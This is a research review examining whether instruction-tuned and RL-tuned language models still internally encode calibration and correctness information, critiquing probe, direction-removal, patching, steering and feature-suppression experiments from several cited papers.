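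Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning on code. Their prompts paired names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked for one name's task, which the probe had to identify from the hidden state. The base model's probe fell from 86.4% accuracy to 71.4% by the last checkpoint, while a probe refitted at that checkpoint reached 79.2%, recovering about half of the drop. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the other half doesn't measure how much information was lost, because the two probes don't cleanly separate rotation from information loss. Their probes also detected information given in the prompt, not whether an answer was correct.

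*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning frequently made frozen safety probes unreliable, while quantisation (storing the model's weights with less precision) mostly didn't. Realigning the new hidden states with the old ones, without using labels, repaired every probe that needed it, so the information had evidently survived in a different form. But in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), frozen probes trained on a base model to recognise which step of a solution it was on were still 87% to 100% accurate on the tuned model. Whether a probe's direction survives fine-tuning therefore depends on what it encodes, and correctness probes have to be tested separately.

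### Truth, refusal and confidence after tuning

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested frozen truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned versions. They gave each model four labelled examples and then a simple statement to classify as true or false. For each model, they used five datasets to compute the average hidden state of true statements minus that of false ones, then tested the resulting direction on a sixth dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent for the base and instruction-tuned models.

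| Test statements | Base model, own probe | Tuned model, own probe | Tuned model, frozen base probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The probe trained on the base model, applied unchanged to the tuned model, averaged 93.3%, slightly above the 92.7% of the tuned model's own probe. Results were similar for a version with only supervised fine-tuning and for the Mistral models. The two probes' directions also had a high cosine similarity. These results are the strongest evidence here that tuning can leave a truth-related direction in place.

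Whether the direction represents truth or just the model's verdict is less clear. Du and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, where the model was about to output "TRUE" or "FALSE". On easy statements the verdict is usually right, so a probe that detected only the coming verdict would score well too. In Lu's experiments, a direction for self-judgement transferred between subjects even when it favoured wrong answers. The frozen probe might therefore show that the models represent verdicts in the same way. Du and colleagues also used supplied statements rather than the models' own answers, and measured accuracy rather than calibration.

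The result was different for refusal. Du and colleagues found a direction in each model that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Removing the tuned model's own direction from its hidden states cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. The fact that one direction survives fine-tuning is therefore little evidence that another does.

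They also looked at where the models store facts. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced one of its hidden states with the matching state from a true statement, and measured how far the verdict moved towards "TRUE". The positions and layers where this worked were nearly identical in the Llama base and tuned models, with correlations of at least 0.98. Hidden states copied from the base model into the tuned one almost always worked, but those copied in the other direction often failed. Tuning apparently added new representations, but the tuned model could still use the old ones.

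None of this explains why tuned models are more confident. Du and colleagues compared entropy neurons, last-layer neurons that adjust how widely the output probabilities spread without changing which token ranks first. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons don't account for the difference in confidence. The fault may still lie in the step from hidden states to output, but this experiment didn't locate it.

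### What Miao and Ungar transferred

Miao and Ungar call overconfidence in tuned models a readout failure. Their prompts asked models to solve problems and did not mention confidence. They took the hidden state at the end of each prompt and used ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, to predict the share of 50 sampled answers that were right.

In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy grouped into bins, though binning averages out some of the noise. The probe's average scores for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 if both groups of scores are normally distributed with equal spread. On test questions, the probe explained at most 55% of the variation in success rates. In a separate appendix analysis that reduced hidden states to 200 dimensions, directions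 for accuracy explained no more than about 31%. The paper doesn't discuss the difference between the 55% and 31% figures.

Because the probe reads the end of the prompt, it can only separate questions the model often gets right from those it often gets wrong. Question difficulty, topic or another model's hidden states might predict much of the same difference. The paper has no question-only or cross-model baseline, even in its appendices, which contain the prompts and further analyses of the angle between the accuracy and stated-confidence directions.

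A correlation of 0.80 doesn't show that the accuracy signal is well calibrated, as the paper describes it, because halving every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. When Miao and Ungar later needed usable probabilities, they fitted an isotonic curve from the probe's outputs to accuracy on validation questions, so part of the calibration came from labels.

Next they fitted a probe for stated confidence, using prompts that asked the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem. The two probes' weights had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Ying and colleagues showed that a small ordinary cosine can mislead, but the appendix reports further evidence. After ten directions for stated confidence were removed, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explained variance, and the highest correlation between the two sets of directions was 0.40. So the model seems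 to encode accuracy and stated confidence mostly separately, with some overlap.

Separate directions can arise without a readout failure, though. If a model's stated confidence has little to do with its accuracy, probes for the two will learn different directions because they are predicting different things. The low cosine similarity reflects this poor calibration inside the model, and it doesn't show that the model had a usable estimate of its accuracy and failed to report it.

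Miao and Ungar found that directions for confidence and accuracy pointed in roughly opposite ways (cosine −0.63) when a prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, and they attribute this to interference from reasoning. But the prompt in their appendix asks for the rating before the solution, and they report using hidden states from the end of the prompt throughout, so the model hadn't written any reasoning by that point.

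The comparison between base and tuned models comes last. For each question, Miao and Ungar varied the instructions to make a base model state high or low confidence. They subtracted the average hidden state of the low-confidence cases from that of the high-confidence ones, and averaged the differences over questions. They then added this vector, at various strengths, to the hidden states of the tuned model while it stated its confidence:

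| Tuned model | Strongest negative | No change | Strongest positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 | 63.2 | 90.2 |

The figures are average stated confidence in percent. The vector for stated confidence clearly still works after tuning, but Miao and Ungar report no such test for accuracy. They take the result as a sign of a readout failure, yet they also report that stated confidence and accuracy have nearly orthogonal directions. That one direction survived is therefore almost no reason to believe that the other did. A model could have lost all information about its accuracy and still respond to this vector.

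They also used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer each question. On MATH, this reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The probe was trained on labels and the unsteered confidence was not, so the comparison favours the probe, as it does elsewhere. The results table also appears to list base models, which would leave the calibration of tuned models untested.

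The missing experiment is to train the accuracy probe on the base model, freeze it, and use it to predict the tuned model's success rates. It would also involve refitting the probe on the tuned model and testing whether the base model's hidden states predict the tuned model's success equally well.

### Mapping tuned hidden states back to the base model

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids one of the main weaknesses of correctness probes by using no right-or-wrong labels. The method feeds a tuned model's answer to each question into its base model, then uses the average probability that the base model gives the answer's tokens as the new confidence.

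Running a second model is expensive, so they also trained a linear map from the tuned model's final hidden state h′ to the base model's final hidden state h for the same text, by minimising

‖Wh′ + b − h‖²

The base model's output layer then turned the mapped state into token probabilities. These are the ECEs on two sets of factual questions, with temperature scaling, which does use labels, for comparison:

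| Model and questions | Tuned model | Base model re-reads | Linear map | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.090 |
| Olmo2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.130 |
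| Olmo2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.230 | 0.271 | 0.074 |

On TriviaQA the map recovered most of the improvement from re-reading. It also worked at each stage of Olmo2's tuning, with an ECE of 0.058 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.027 after DPO and 0.031 after reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions even the base model was far from calibrated when reading the tuned model's answers, so a faithful map back to it couldn't produce good calibration either.

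Tan and colleagues cautiously conclude that tuning doesn't entirely destroy calibration information. Their result is better evidence for retention than a low ECE from a label-trained probe would be, because the calibration must come from the base model or the tuned model's hidden states. It is hard to tell which, because the map learns from the base model's hidden states and uses its output layer, and the base model therefore supplies much of the calibration.

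Some of the gain may also come from rescaling. If the two models have nearly the same output layer and the map divides every hidden state by T, it also divides the output scores by T, which is temperature scaling. DACA, an earlier method, fits a single temperature to make the tuned model's probabilities match the base model's. On MMLU, this single temperature did about as well on ECE as the linear map's full matrix, with 0.047, 0.070 and 0.056 for Llama, Qwen and Olmo2, compared with 0.034, 0.089 and 0.053 for the map. The map had clearly better Brier scores for Llama (0.150 against 0.180) and Olmo2 (0.177 against 0.190), which suggests that it recovered more than scale in those two models, but not in Qwen.

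The map transferred well. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another, its average ECE barely changed, while temperature scaling's rose by 0.089. They also report that answers above any given confidence threshold were more accurate with the map. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because lowering every confidence also raises accuracy above a fixed threshold by letting fewer answers through. Comparing equal numbers of accepted answers would remove this effect.

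A useful control would map an unrelated model's hidden states to the base model's in the same way. If this gave equally good calibration, the method would require only a general representation of the text, not information that tuning had specifically preserved. Without this control, BaseCal shows that one can approximately reconstruct the base model's token probabilities from the tuned model's hidden states, but not that the tuned model still represents them as its uncertainty about whether the answer is right.

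### Difficulty probes during reinforcement learning

A refitted probe can keep the same AUROC even if the information it relies on changes. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) provides some evidence that reinforcement learning can cause such a change. Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics problems and saved a checkpoint after every step. The model's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%.

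At each checkpoint they refitted two difficulty probes. One predicted how hard people had found a set of competition problems. The other predicted how hard language models had found GSM8K problems, estimated from many models' results on a public leaderboard. The labels stayed fixed, so changes in which problems this model could solve can't explain changes in the probes' scores.

The probes for human difficulty stayed stable or improved, particularly in the middle layers, while the probes for model-derived difficulty got worse across most early and middle layers, by up to 50%. With the overall trend over training removed, checkpoints with better human-difficulty probes tended to have higher test accuracy, but the relationship was weakly negative for model-derived difficulty. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are very similar, so the reported significance of these relationships is probably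 overstated.

Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the human difficulty signal and overwrites the noisier model-derived one. But the two kinds of label came from different problems, so the type of problem could explain the result, rather than whether humans or models found it hard. The probe comparison also used only one training run and 500 questions per probe. And the model-derived labels describe the success of other models, so the decline in that signal doesn't show that the trained model's internal signal of its own ability weakened.

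Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't seem to have the same effect. In the paper's four pairs of Llama base and tuned models, the correlation for model-derived difficulty was 0.05 to 0.10 higher after tuning, and the correlation for human difficulty changed by less than 0.02. The decline may therefore be specific to reinforcement learning on mathematics, or to this model.

If the pattern does hold for correctness probes, a refitted probe could compensate for a weaker signal about which questions are hard for language models by relying more on which are hard for people. Its AUROC might stay at 0.80 even though less of it came from difficulty specific to language models. Repeating the question-only and cross-model controls at each checkpoint would reveal this, because the baselines' scores would rise toward the probe's while the probe's stayed the same.

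## Telling what is decodable from what the model represents or uses

Even a probe that passed every check so far would still be a tool that researchers built and trained. Its success would show that someone can work out from the hidden states whether an answer is right. The strong form of the retained-calibration claim also says that the model itself has an estimate of this. Getting there takes three separate claims:

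- **Decodable:** some classifier can recover the quantity from the hidden state.
- **Represented:** part of the hidden state tracks the quantity itself, and not only things that happen to accompany it in the data.
- **Used:** later steps of the computation depend on that part, so changing it changes what the model does.

A probe can decode a quantity that the model doesn't use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property couldn't help with the task, yet probes could still decode it from the models' hidden states.

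A probe that performs at chance also doesn't show that the model lacks information about whether it is right. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each 1 or −1, and the model is right exactly when their signs agree. A linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But a later layer can compute whether the model is right by multiplying the two numbers.

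### How much a linear probe can fit by itself

A linear probe on a large hidden state has enough weights to fit labels that have nothing to do with the model. Cover and Efron give the exact count. Take N points in d dimensions with no accidental alignments among them. There are 2ᴺ ways to label the points right or wrong, and a linear classifier without a constant can produce

C(N, d) = 2 · Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d−1

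of them. The constant b acts as one more dimension, so a probe on 4,096 numbers has d = 4,097. It can fit every possible labelling of 4,097 points, and exactly half of all labellings of 8,194. The change around that midpoint is abrupt. By the approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, the probe can fit about 98% of labellings of 8,000 points but only 1% of labellings of 8,400.

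Many probe experiments are well below these numbers. Cheang and colleagues trained each probe on 2,000 answers from LLaMA-3-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so an unrestricted linear probe could have fitted the training set perfectly even if the labels had been random. Penalising large weights makes this harder, but a perfect fit to training data is still no evidence about the model.

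Testing on new answers solves most of this problem, because a probe that has memorised coin flips scores 0.5 on them. It helps less when the same people or topics appear in the training and test data, and not at all when the probe has learned a real rule from the labels. For example, the hidden states may encode which year a question is about, and the probe may learn from the labels that the model is usually wrong about recent years. That rule will also work on new questions, so the test can't show whether the model had already used the year to estimate its own success or only the probe did.

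### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their probes read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising words and memorising a label for each. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

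| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real task, but the large network could have got most of its score by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity is probably easier to recover from the first layer.

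Belinkov notes that it's less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences, and correctness is a property of a whole answer. A control task needs a unit that recurs the way words do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from the chain into another run will succeed, and success is more common for early positions. One control gave every position a fixed random label. A second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B.

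For correctness probes, the recurring unit can be the person or topic a question is about. These invented AUROCs come from new questions about people who also appear in training:

| Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.80 |
| One random label per person | 0.92 |
| Real, shuffled among each person's questions | 0.73 |

The 0.92 shows that the probe can recognise people and memorise a label for each. The selectivity of −0.12 doesn't show that the real probe relied on memorising, because a person's identity fully determines the random label but only partly determines the real one. The shuffled labels are more informative because they preserve only how often the model is right about each person, so a probe can score 0.73 from those averages alone. The other 0.07 comes from differences between questions about the same person, which may just mean that birth years are harder than professions. If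 no person appears in both training and test data, the random-label probe scores 0.5 and the control is uninformative.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks, that random labels can't be in the representation. Random labels depend on word identity, which hidden states do contain. The paper's own probing method scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This count reflects the effort of extracting the labels as well as the final accuracy.

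A simple correctness probe can be highly selective even if it uses only question difficulty. High selectivity therefore does not show that a representation encodes correctness, although a survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes it to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

Belinkov's review covers several other weaknesses of probing. A probe's score means little without a baseline, such as the score of a probe trained on a model with random weights. Researchers disagree about whether to use simple probes, which are easier to interpret, or complex ones, which extract more. They can look only for properties they have labeled, and their datasets are imperfect stand-ins for the tasks they care about. Belinkov's main concern is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's score can't show whether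 the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov recommends interventions to test this.

### Removing the probe's direction

The most common intervention deletes whatever lies along the probe's direction and lets the model continue. With ŵ the probe's weights scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing a probe's direction from a model usually leaves the information there. Researchers therefore can't conclude, as they usually do, that the model needed the information if performance drops after the removal, or that it didn't use the information if performance holds. Jiang trained small networks to track a running quantity, such as whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones, and probed them for it. After the removal, a refitted probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

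For example, suppose the hidden state is h = (y, y) and the probe reads the first number. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number. If the model also reads the first number, its performance collapses even though y is still available. If the model reads the second number, its performance doesn't change even though the model depends on y completely.

Jiang's remedy was to keep fitting probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beat chance or a fixed limit was reached. On two of the three tasks, removing one direction had reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The models therefore depended heavily on a signal that had seemed unused when only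 one direction was removed.

One run in the tenth combination fits the opposite pattern. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, but the model still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear version of the quantity at that layer.

Thorough removal also damages anything that overlaps with the deleted directions. If familiarity with a name has a direction whose cosine with the probe's is 0.6, removing the probe's direction shortens the familiarity signal by 20%, and removing dozens of directions can weaken it much more. Removing random directions doesn't control for this, because in a space of thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. For a correctness probe, a better control is to remove directions for familiarity and self-judgement separately and compare the effects. Researchers should also measure how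 the model's confidence, refusals and rechecking change, because a model could lose its estimate of whether an answer is right and still give the same answer.

### Patching and steering

Patching copies a hidden state, or part of one, from one run into another. If the second run then behaves like the first, the copied part was enough to produce the difference in behavior. In one of Jiang's larger models, copying the whole state at a late layer restored over 97% of the difference between a clean and a corrupted input, although deleting any single direction there had almost no effect. But a whole hidden state contains everything the model has computed at that position, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of correctness information.

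Copying only the part along the probe's direction is more specific, but it can produce a false positive. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues, who found that such a patch can act through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and no later layer uses it. The second number is always 0 on ordinary text, but increasing it would raise the model's confidence. The direction (1, 1) separates right from wrong perfectly. Copying the component along it from a right answer, (1, 0), into a wrong one, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1), and confidence rises. This result wrongly suggests that the model uses its representation of correctness to set its confidence.

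Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state, h′ = h + a·w, and can mislead in the same way. It shows that the model responds to a push along w, but ordinary inputs may never produce such a push. Steering along one direction is also weak evidence for a claim about another, as with Miao and Ungar's vector for stated confidence.

How well a direction predicts an outcome is also a poor guide to the effect of changing it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this on individual features in four models, on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition. They fitted a linear probe from each feature to the probability of the answer, then compared the change the probe implied with the actual change when they set the feature to zero. The probe got the sign right in only 17% to 35% of cases with a nonzero effect, while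 the model's gradients (its local sensitivity to small changes) got it right in 91% to 97%. The comparison puts the probes at some disadvantage because they read only the last token. When a feature was active only at earlier tokens, they implied no change, which counted as an error. Still, for small steering steps, typical probe coefficients were over a hundred times too large.

### When a probe beats the model at multiple choice

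Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, offer striking evidence that models hold knowledge they don't use. They trained a linear probe to pick the right option from the hidden state just before the model answers, and compared the probe's choices with the model's. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent and the probe's gain in percentage points. BBQ is a test of social bias.

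| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ, age | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| BBQ, religion | 79.6 | +0.7 | 67.6 | +10.6 |
| GSM8K | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA, medical | 72.3 | −0.3 | 75.7 | 0.0 |

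Park and colleagues conclude that many of the model's errors come from failing to use knowledge it has. But the probe was trained on labelled answers and took thousands of numbers as input, so it could also have learned which kinds of answer each test counts as correct. The pattern of gains favours this explanation. About half of the BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer, and the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases and the probe in 38% to 51%. A classifier can easily learn from labels to choose it more often, but it can't learn from them the facts needed for new science or medical questions, where the gain almost disappears.

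The probe can't have identified the correct option alone, though, because it outputs an option number without receiving the text of the options. The hidden state must already distinguish one option from the others by some relevant property. That property may be truth, or it may be something like caution, in which case the probe learned from the labels that cautious options tend to be correct on this test. Probes mostly failed to transfer between datasets. One exception was transfer from TruthfulQA to BBQ's age questions, and both tests reward resisting a tempting answer.

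Park and colleagues also adjusted the hidden states so that the model's choice followed the probe's. This raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5% on TruthfulQA and from 59.9% to 76.8% on BBQ's age questions. The probe's prediction can therefore control the output, but the result doesn't show where that prediction came from, because the method would work just as well if the probe had learned it from labels. When Qwen wrote free-form answers instead, the same method raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

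Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) interpret a similar gap in the same way in *Structured but Silent*. They trained probes on 1,600 user requests, each labelled as one of eight types according to what a model would need to fulfil it. The probes were right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, while the models themselves did much worse when they had to name the type after seeing four examples. But the types follow the researchers' own rules. For instance, "Find a hotel" counts as only looking up information even if the user means to book. A probe trained on 1,600 examples is much more likely to learn such rules than a model shown four. A fairer comparison would train the model's output on the same labels, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT2-XL.

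### Suppressing features for uncertainty and error

Patel and colleagues found separate features for uncertainty and for error, so they could test more directly whether the two models use these features. They set chosen features to zero at the last token and measured how the models then answered multiple-choice questions.

Suppressing the most harmful single uncertainty feature lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. Of the 137 error features tested in Llama, 68% had almost no effect when suppressed, and the average change in accuracy was −0.03 points. The paper calls the error features functionally inert.

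This does not clearly show that the model holds a signal without using it. A classifier trained on the error features alone was near chance at predicting errors, so there was hardly any signal to use. They also suppressed these features one at a time, which Jiang's results show can reveal little when information is spread out, as it may well be here. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues found that no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained more than 35%. If a model did represent that an answer was probably wrong, suppressing that representation should mostly change its confidence on wrong answers, and an average over all answers can hide that change.

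Suppressing 55 of the mixed features, those associated with both uncertainty and error, raised Llama's accuracy on new questions from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut the average entropy of its answer probabilities from 0.824 to 0.205. Suppressing a matched set of random features changed almost nothing. Patel and colleagues conclude that the mixed features harm the model's output.

Their figures suggest the opposite for calibration. With four options, an average entropy of 0.205 is possible only if the model gives its top choice an average probability of at least 0.85. It was right 63% of the time, so its ECE must have been at least 0.22. These features were apparently keeping the model's confidence lower, and without them it became badly overconfident. This is evidence that the model uses internal uncertainty. That uncertainty was also visible in the output, where the original entropy predicted correctness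 slightly better (AUROC 0.805) than the three best mixed features (0.787).

### Two explanations for overconfidence

According to the readout account, a tuned model still computes a good estimate of whether it is right, but a later step fails to pass it on. Alternatively, the model's hidden states encode features such as the topic, how familiar a name is and how many steps a problem needs, and the probe learns from labels how to combine them into an estimate that the model itself never makes. Similarly, an insurer can predict a driver's accident risk from age and mileage even if the driver has never thought about it.

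The second account explains more of the evidence. It explains why some probes need new labels for each kind of task, and why probes are calibrated mostly on the kind of data they were trained on. It also fits the success of the predictor that Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained without the model's hidden states. Even the private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found is compatible with it, because a model can encode whether it has stored a fact without estimating how likely its answer is to be right. When a probe's output matches the model's judgement of its own answers, as with Lu's directions, the probe may be decoding an estimate that is the model's own but just as overconfident as the model's output.

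Removing the probe's signal from a tuned model can't decide between the accounts, because the model's output confidence should hardly change under either account. Either the output has stopped using the estimate, or there never was an estimate. Researchers could also remove the signal from the base model and check whether its token probabilities lose their calibration, with familiarity and self-judgement removed separately as controls. Suppose they do, and the frozen probe still works in the tuned model, but removing the signal there no longer affects confidence. Then tuning has broken the link between the signal and the model's confidence. If removal doesn't affect the base model's calibration either, there was probably no link for tuning to break.

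The readout account is most plausible for the uncertainty in the base model's token probabilities. These are the base model's own output, so no separate evidence is needed that it uses them. BaseCal reconstructs these probabilities from the tuned model's hidden states. If it passes the control with an unrelated model, it is a better starting point for defending the account than a probe trained on correctness.
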